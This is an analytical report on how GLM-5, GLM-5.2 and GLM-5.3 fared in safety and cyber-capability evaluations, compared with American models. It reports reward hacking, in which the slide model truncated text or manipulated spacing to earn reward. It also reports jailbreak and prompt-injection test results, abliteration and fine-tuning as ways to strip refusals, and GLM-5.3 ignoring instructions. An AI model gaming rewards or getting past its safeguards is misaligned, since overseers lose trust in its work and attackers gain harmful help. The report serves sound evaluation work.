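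Z.ai's account of GLM-5's training contains little about safety. The company fine-tuned the base model on examples of general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, meant to improve general behaviour, it rewarded "foundational correctness" (following instructions and avoiding errors), "emotional intelligence" (sounding empathetic and natural) and "task-specific quality" in work such as writing and translation. Zeng and colleagues do not list refusing harmful requests among the aims.

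Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 to refuse harmful requests and not disclosed it. The model refused nearly all the harmful political requests in EuroSafeAI's test, so some part of its training taught it to refuse. Chinese rules also require companies to carry out a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, but companies need not publish the results.

Z.ai trained GLM-5 for empathy but reports no measurement of sycophancy. This omission matters because a model that learns to please people may also learn to agree with them when they are wrong.

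Zeng and colleagues describe one kind of misbehaviour that safety researchers study, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developer wanted. Z.ai trained a specialised version of GLM-5 to make slides and rewarded layouts that fitted the page. The model sometimes got the reward by cutting off text that was too long or by manipulating the spacing, and Z.ai then closed these loopholes in the software that measured the layout. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a problem of slide quality and don't report whether the finished GLM-5 cheats at other work, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code.

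Z.ai's report on GLM-5 also presents skill with software vulnerabilities purely as an achievement. GLM-5 succeeded on 43.2 per cent of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, nearly double GLM-4.7's 23.5 per cent. This skill is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it, but the report does not discuss its use by attackers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 covers tests of whether the model helps with harmful requests, whether it is honest, and whether it stays safe as an agent, including when someone hides instructions in material it reads (prompt injection). Anthropic also looked for deception, sabotage and other signs that the model has aims of its own, and measured abilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. On 10 February, Anthropic added links to a separate report on the risk of sabotage. In that report, it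 said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", and listed monitoring, security controls and audits as protections.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex covers refusals of prohibited content, accidental harm by a coding agent (such as deleting a user's data), and dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rates "High" in cybersecurity if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definite evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution and added safeguards.

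Z.ai gave GLM-5 no comparable rating. GLM-5 scored 21 points below GPT-5.3-Codex on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, so it was probably also weaker at attacking computers. But that is a guess based on a general test, and developers should not leave outsiders to guess about this ability when they cannot recall a model's weights.

The American companies assessed their own models, and a long system card does not prove that a model is safe, but it does give critics something to examine. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, the third of the company's safety levels. He also wrote that Anthropic's process for such decisions "is breaking down" and was not on track to be reliable for Opus 5. Z.ai has not described such a process for GLM-5, so critics could not examine it in the same way.

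Company-wide ratings also favour Anthropic and OpenAI. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies and is published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Anthropic led five of the six areas and OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. The previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), concluded that even the strongest companies lacked the concrete safeguards and independent oversight that such powerful systems require.

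### The promise Zhipu made in Seoul

In May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to publish a safety framework explaining this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

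Zhipu did not publish a framework by that deadline. It released GLM-5 exactly a year after the Paris summit ended, and neither of its documents on the model mentions a framework, a threshold or the commitments.

The commitments define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Zhipu could argue that GLM-5 fell short and was exempt. This argument would be awkward because, in the company's own publicity, Zeng and colleagues write that the anonymous trial on OpenRouter silenced doubts about whether Chinese models "could compete at the frontier level". By August 2026 the company was taking at least some precautions, letting security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it released the weights.

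### How EuroSafeAI scored GLM-5

EuroSafeAI, which is based in Zurich and works with researchers at the University of Toronto, gave GLM-5 a C in its *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026). The total score, 63 out of 100, is the unweighted average of four parts. EuroSafeAI describes the scores as preliminary, and despite its name, the certificate is not an official approval under European law.

In April 2026, EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) listed 14 models. These are GLM-5 and the main American models on the list (the last column is calculated from the other scores):

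| Model | Human rights | Sociopolitical harm | Historical revisionism | Anti-authoritarian | Total | Total without revisionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.3 | 99 | 97.2 | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.2 | 100 | 79.1 | 79 | 84 | 86 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 76.4 | 100 | 1.94 | 78 | 64 | 85 |
| GLM-5 | 73 | 96 | 0 | 82 | 63 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3 | 92 | 2.24 | 80 | 61 | 80 |
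| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 66.9 | 88 | 1.98 | 77 | 58 | 77 |

Neither of the 5 February models is on this list. GPT-5-Codex is an earlier Codex model than GPT-5.3-Codex, and EuroSafeAI has not published a comparison of GLM-5 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The human rights part uses a test that Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each restriction is either minor or severe, and happens in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. The model being tested comments on the government's action, and a second model rates the comment from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

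The certificate does not explain how such ratings become a score out of 100. If the conversion is linear, GLM-5's 73 corresponds to an average rating of about 2.1, close to "conditionally reject". GPT-5.2's 79.2 would correspond to about 1.8, so the difference between the two is small.

To get full marks, a model would have to strongly reject every restriction, including minor ones that many people would accept after a disaster. That is a questionable ideal, but Samway and colleagues found that most models endorsed restrictions more readily than the four people they asked about 20 of the scenarios. Most models also became more accepting when the scenarios were in Chinese or Hindi. The certificate doesn't state which languages EuroSafeAI used, so GLM-5's score may not hold for its users in China.

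**Sociopolitical harm.** *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests for help with surveillance, propaganda, election interference, war crimes and similar abuses. One is for a national poster campaign that equates dissent with treason. A classifier checks whether the model's answer provides the harmful help.

The score appears to be the percentage of requests for which the model gave no harmful help. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, shows an unrounded score of 96.2328767, which matches 562 safe answers out of 584. If so, GLM-5 gave harmful help with 21 to 26 requests. It did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two OpenAI models, and better than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1.

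This is the best evidence that GLM-5 has some working safeguards, though it applies only to the model as Z.ai released it, not to copies users have modified. Pandey and colleagues also attacked several older open-weight models with methods designed to break their safeguards, but the certificate's code lists only one task for this benchmark, so GLM-5's score of 96 probably reflects plain requests rather than jailbreak attempts.

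**Anti-authoritarian alignment.** EuroSafeAI's *Research Line* describes three components: the F-scale, a mid-twentieth-century psychological questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes; FavScore, a measure of how favourable a model's answers are towards political leaders; and an analysis of the people a model names as role models.

GLM-5 scored 82, higher than any American model on the list. Only Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next scored higher, with 83. A model can express democratic attitudes on a questionnaire and still avoid subjects that Beijing censors, so checking whether GLM-5 does this would require asking it about those subjects directly.

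### The zero for historical revisionism

The fourth part uses a dataset from *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), which contains 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a revisionist one. One event is the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which contaminated nearby villages. In the revisionist account, it was a small industrial accident or never happened.

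Each event appears in 11 kinds of request, such as a plain question, a newspaper article or a museum label, for a total of 5,500 prompts. Three judge models decide by majority whether an answer is closer to the factual account. If it is not, they rate it from 1 (presents the revisionist account as true) to 4 (mostly factual). Ortu and colleagues ran the test once with neutral requests and once with requests that explicitly asked for the revisionist version.

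The paper did not test GLM-5, but its results help to interpret GLM-5's score of zero. The five models it tested gave factual answers to between 68 and 89 per cent of neutral requests. The weakest was Mistral 7B, which is far smaller than GLM-5. If GLM-5's zero came from neutral requests, the model would have given no factual answer about any of the 500 events, which is not believable.

A very low score is more plausible if EuroSafeAI used the requests for revisionism. All five models usually complied with those, and only 3 to 19 per cent of their answers stayed close to the facts. A zero would then mean that GLM-5 wrote false history whenever it was asked to. That would be a real weakness, but very different from producing falsehoods unprompted, and most models in the study would share it.

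Even this explanation doesn't fit the other models' scores well. Five of the 14 models scored between 79 and 97.2, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.29, and the other eight scored below 3. Four of those eight, including GLM-5, scored zero, although every model in the original study gave at least a few factual answers under pressure. The eight lowest scorers include models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, while two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Next, scored above 93. GLM-5's zero is therefore poor evidence that it repeats Chinese state propaganda.

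The other four low scores are 1.94, 1.96, 1.98 and 2.24. These would be strange percentages for such different models but ordinary averages on the judges' scale from 1 to 4. EuroSafeAI may have mixed two scales in one column. If so, GLM-5's zero cannot be a rating, because the scale starts at 1, and may stand for a missing result.

EuroSafeAI's software appears to mishandle missing results. DeepSeek V3.2 had scored 95.06 for revisionism in April, but its later certificate shows "undefined" for that part and "NaN" (not a number) as the total. The software still graded both D, the lowest grade. The code's documentation, jacobemmerson's *AI Safety Benchmarks & Certification*, also lists unfinished work, including two features that the revisionism test needs: majority voting among the judges and a way to combine the results of benchmarks with several tasks.

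The zero is too doubtful to count as a finding about GLM-5, though none of this proves that it is an error. Without that score, GLM-5 would average 84 and receive an A, and the gap to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would shrink from 25 points to less than two.

### Opus 4.6 on a later version of the scale

By June, a later edition of EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* had dropped the revisionism scores and no longer listed GLM-5. It ranked Opus 4.6 second of 17 models with 79 points: 71 for human rights, 100 for sociopolitical harm and 66 for anti-authoritarian alignment.

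The scale changed between the two editions, so comparing these figures with GLM-5's doesn't show that GLM-5 is better on human rights or much more opposed to authoritarianism. On the anti-authoritarian part, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 80 to 68, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 56.7 to 68. DeepSeek also lost 13 points on human rights. Because the changes were this large and went in both directions, one edition's scores can't be converted into the other's.

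The sociopolitical scores moved much less, by one point for each model, so they give the most usable comparison. Opus 4.6 scored 100 and GLM-5 scored 96, which suggests that Opus 4.6 refuses such requests slightly more reliably.

### Behaviour that neither Z.ai nor EuroSafeAI tested

| Behaviour | GLM-5's result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful political requests | 96 | Tested and sound |
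| Preferring democratic to authoritarian values | 82 | Tested and sound |
| Opposing restrictions on human rights | 73 | Tested, within the range of the American models |
| Resisting historical revisionism | 0 | Unclear |
| Resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection | none | Not tested |
| Avoiding deception and sycophancy | none | Not tested |
| Refusing help with weapons or cyberattacks | none | Not tested |

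In this table, "not tested" means that neither Z.ai nor EuroSafeAI reported a result. Whether GLM-5 would pass or fail those tests is unknown, even if it scored well on others.

*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, suggests that refusing plain requests may reveal little about a model's resistance to adversarial ones. In its refusal tests, Chinese models scored between 94.7 and 99.7 per cent and American ones between 39.5 and 50.4. On adversarial robustness, GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent and Claude 90.2, while several Chinese models scored between 40 and 70. These ranges describe groups of models and do not establish how well GLM-5 resists jailbreaks, but they are a reason not to treat its score of 96 as evidence that it does.

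Results for other GLM models are only a rough guide too, because their post-training differed from GLM-5's. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested agents against attacks that reach them through "skills", packages of instructions and files that an agent loads to perform a task. One part of the benchmark has 26 cases, covering risks such as poisoned documents and compromised software components:

| Model and software | Successful attacks out of 26 |
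|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 5 |
| GLM-5.1 in Codex | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 7 |

GLM-5.1 was about as resistant as OpenAI's models here. Opus 4.6 did best, but it beat GLM-5.1 by only two cases when both ran in Claude Code, a difference that could easily be chance.

An older and smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, did much worse against American rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reproduces results from a Stanford test of whether models refuse requests that laws or company policies prohibit. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.55 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-5 scored 0.93. The gap was widest in the category that includes security risks, where GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.29 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. A Qwen model from Alibaba scored 0.79 overall, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4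 scored 0.40, so Chinese origin does not explain GLM-4.5-Air's low score.

GLM-5 would be easy to misuse if it behaved like GLM-4.5-Air, but it may not, because it is a much larger model with a new base and new post-training. Z.ai could have found out by running the same public test on GLM-5.

Chinese authorities have also tested earlier GLM models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, evaluated 15 Chinese models in July 2025, including four from Zhipu. The institute rated nine as medium risk and four as safer. Because it anonymized most of the results, outsiders cannot tell how Zhipu's models did. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing body, did name the GLM model it assessed, but that was GLM-5.2.

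## Official and nonprofit tests of GLM-5.2

Government institutes in three countries and a safety nonprofit tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it in June 2026. The model has the same size and base model as GLM-5 but different post-training. The testers give no scores for GLM-5 in their text or tables, so any conclusions about GLM-5 from their findings are inferences.

The fullest account is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI completed it on 8 July and published it nine days later.

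### How CAISI measured ability

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It chose a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. CAISI checked that neither the compression nor its set-up had harmed the model's performance by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition.

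CAISI then combined results from many tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking human exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For overall ability, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI plots the abilities on the Elo scale, with tasks in place of opponents, so a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten.

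GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a separate cybersecurity chart, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier.

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 appear only in the charts. CAISI's table of individual scores compares GLM-5.2 with newer models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected organisations. These are some of the results (in per cent):

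| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
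| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve real issues in Python projects | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in mathematics when CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai. Without the prompt, its scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It trailed the American models by wide margins in programming and security.

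Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI disagreed because the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI wrote. CAISI has not published the tasks, so developers can't have trained on them.

PortBench is also relevant to the charge of benchmaxxing. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only six points on the public SWE-bench Verified but by 36 on PortBench, as the critics would predict. The comparison with Opus 4.8 supports them less. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and 19 on PortBench, but if the scores are treated as success rates, GLM-5.2's odds of success were slightly under half of Opus 4.8's on both tests. GPT-5.5 may just be especially good at porting whole programs.

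CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified, lower than the 77.8 that Z.ai reported for GLM-5 in February. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, software and token limits, so the difference does not mean that the newer model is worse.

### Cyber tests in Britain and Japan

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the models attempted each of 70 short security tasks five times. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the other two models at every level of difficulty.

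GLM-5.2 did less well on a long attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. AISI also could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track during a long task.

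AISI estimated from the two kinds of test that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. It was cheaper to use than the models it matched. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

Different evaluators have reported fairly similar scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI first measured 21.4 per cent. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported 24 per cent, close to the 24.4 that Z.ai later reported. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured 21.0 per cent, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

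A low score can also mean that the testers have not found the right set-up, as happened at the Japanese institute. In its first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 17.5. The testers read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that marks its work. After they changed three settings that control how the software handles the model's earlier reasoning, GLM-5.3 rose to 52.1 per cent and GLM-5.2 to 21.0. The British institute says its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

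ExploitBench scores do not measure success against a real target either. Its 41 tasks use known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The tests run V8 alone, without the browser's other defences. The models may also have read about these flaws in training.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI tested refusals separately, with each model set up as the public would use it. The American models had all their usual protections, including any external filters their developers run. GLM-5.2 had only the protections Z.ai had trained into its weights, because people who download the model get no others.

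In one test, CAISI sent 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI also gave the models ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages each completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused in runs of up to 300 messages. The tasks require a working attack but do not mention a victim or criminal purpose. Security researchers do the same work legitimately, which makes it hard to write a sensible rule for refusals, but an attacker can also leave out the purpose.

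GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show that they would have worked.

GLM-5.2's best safety result was on agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection, for example in an email or calendar entry, turns an agent against its user. CAISI tried 31 public attacks across four malicious tasks and selected the most effective one for each case. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. In a second test, which covered only one malicious task, CAISI used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

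Resistance to hijacking protects the model's user but not the people that user might harm, so GLM-5.2 can resist hijacking well and still be easy to misuse.

### SaferAI's evaluation

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, judged GLM-5.2 more harshly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it.

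A test cannot measure a model's ability on tasks the model refuses. If refusals count as failures, a model that could solve 60 per cent of the tasks but refuses half of them may score only 30 per cent, less than a weaker model that attempts every task and solves 40 per cent. Leaving out the refused tasks does not solve the problem, because a model is likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest.

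SaferAI's estimate of the lag behind Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity therefore cannot come from a completed comparison on that test. The estimate is still plausible because it agrees with AISI's four to seven months. CAISI dealt with the problem by testing versions of the American models with their external filters switched off. Those models could still refuse because of their training, so their scores may be too low, and GLM-5.2 may be slightly further behind than CAISI measured.

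Counting refusals as failures makes sense when judging misuse, however, because an attacker gets nothing from a skill if the model refuses to use it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made this point when he said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". By that measure, GLM-5.2 could be more dangerous than Opus 4.7 despite being less capable.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, while SaferAI found that it refused nothing, probably because the tasks were worded differently. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, whereas a test of offensive skill normally just sets the task. GLM-5.2 also refused nothing in CAISI's own tests of offensive skill, and AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its testing. The same explanation may hold for biology, where CAISI asked questions it considered sensitive and SaferAI set tasks with legitimate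 uses, but The Next Web does not describe SaferAI's tasks in enough detail to confirm this.

### Why downloaded safeguards can be removed

CAISI and SaferAI both tested GLM-5.2 without trying to remove its safeguards. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can modify it.

Developers train closed models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run protections on their own servers, such as filters that block those requests, account monitoring, and bans. Z.ai can run such server protections on its own service, but they do not come with the downloaded model, so they do not apply to a person who runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine.

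The trained refusals do come with the weights, but the user can undo them. One way is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Another, which CAISI mentions, is abliteration, in which the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds the pattern that distinguishes them, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Both methods take far less computing power than Z.ai needed to train the model.

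Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they learn of it, but Z.ai cannot update copies of GLM-5.2 that it does not control.

Supporters of open-weight models respond that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

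### What follows for GLM-5

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall. If that is right, GLM-5, an earlier and weaker model than GLM-5.2, was probably weaker than GPT-5.2, and the February comparisons made GLM-5 look better than it was. Those comparisons put the two models about level. Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5 at 50 and GPT-5.2 at 51, and each was ahead on some tests in Z.ai's table.

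The argument assumes that GLM-5.2 would clearly beat GLM-5 on CAISI's tests. The evidence for this is good. Mowshowitz and Lambert both saw a large step forward in June, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* implies that GLM-5.2 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, apparently version 4.1. Artificial Analysis estimated GLM-5's score on that version at 40.

The argument also assumes that "similar" means nearly equal. CAISI's ability scores are estimates with margins of error, so GLM-5.2 could be somewhat better than GPT-5.2 without CAISI detecting it. GLM-5 might then be closer to GPT-5.2 than the argument suggests. CAISI has not published how far apart GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 are on its scale. If GLM-5 were, for example, 100 points below GPT-5.2, it would solve 36 per cent of the tasks that GPT-5.2 solves half the time.

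The last assumption is that CAISI's tests are a fair basis for comparing the models. They cover security, programming, science and mathematics, but not office work, customer support or running a business, where GLM-5 did well. It finished Vending-Bench 2 with $841 more than GPT-5.2. The February claim therefore looks generous for technical work, but CAISI's results don't settle whether it holds in these other areas.

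GLM-5 was probably also behind the 5 February models in cybersecurity, since the later GLM-5.2 matched them on AISI's short tasks. In Z.ai's own table, GLM-5 scored seven points below Opus 4.5 on CyberGym. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by four to seven. GLM-5 came out between those two groups. If it was among the leading open models in cybersecurity, it trailed by roughly four to ten months, which would put it level with closed models from between April and October 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

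The findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards are much harder to apply to GLM-5 than the findings on ability. Later versions are generally more capable, but no similar rule holds for refusals. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more than GLM-5 did, or accidentally weakened GLM-5's refusals while training the model to complete more tasks. GLM-5's good score on EuroSafeAI's political requests does not settle this, because those requests were not about exploits or biology.

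Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by fine-tuning alone, and by its own measurements the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Fine-tuning could change refusals just as much. The only safety finding that applies to GLM-5 is that users can remove its safeguards, because this depends only on having the weights.

### GLM-5.3 and the change in August

CAISI says Z.ai reported no results on cybersecurity, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, and The Next Web adds that the company published no safety framework for the model. Z.ai had changed little in this respect since GLM-5.

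Z.ai handled its next release, GLM-5.3, differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended.

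The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai said it had added a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and further training to make the model reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Z.ai also defended releasing the model, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for defence, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

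The delay was a real change for Z.ai, which in February had presented GLM-5's skill with software vulnerabilities purely as an achievement. But two weeks is a short time to test a model that nobody can withdraw, and the result did not satisfy Z.ai's critics. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), said that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

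Part of that contrast comes from how the companies distribute their models. Anthropic can keep filters around Claude, but no developer can force people to use filters with a model they have downloaded. The figures of 64 to 100 per cent still matter because they show that an attacker would often not need to modify GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's abilities can help people defend their systems.

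Others have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano and colleagues report. In the Japanese institute's tests, it gained control over what the program executes, the most serious level of attack, on eight of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Opus 4.8 did this once and GLM-5.2 never did. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. The figures on how easily its safeguards fail come from Anthropic, which sells competing models and has a commercial interest in the argument against open weights.
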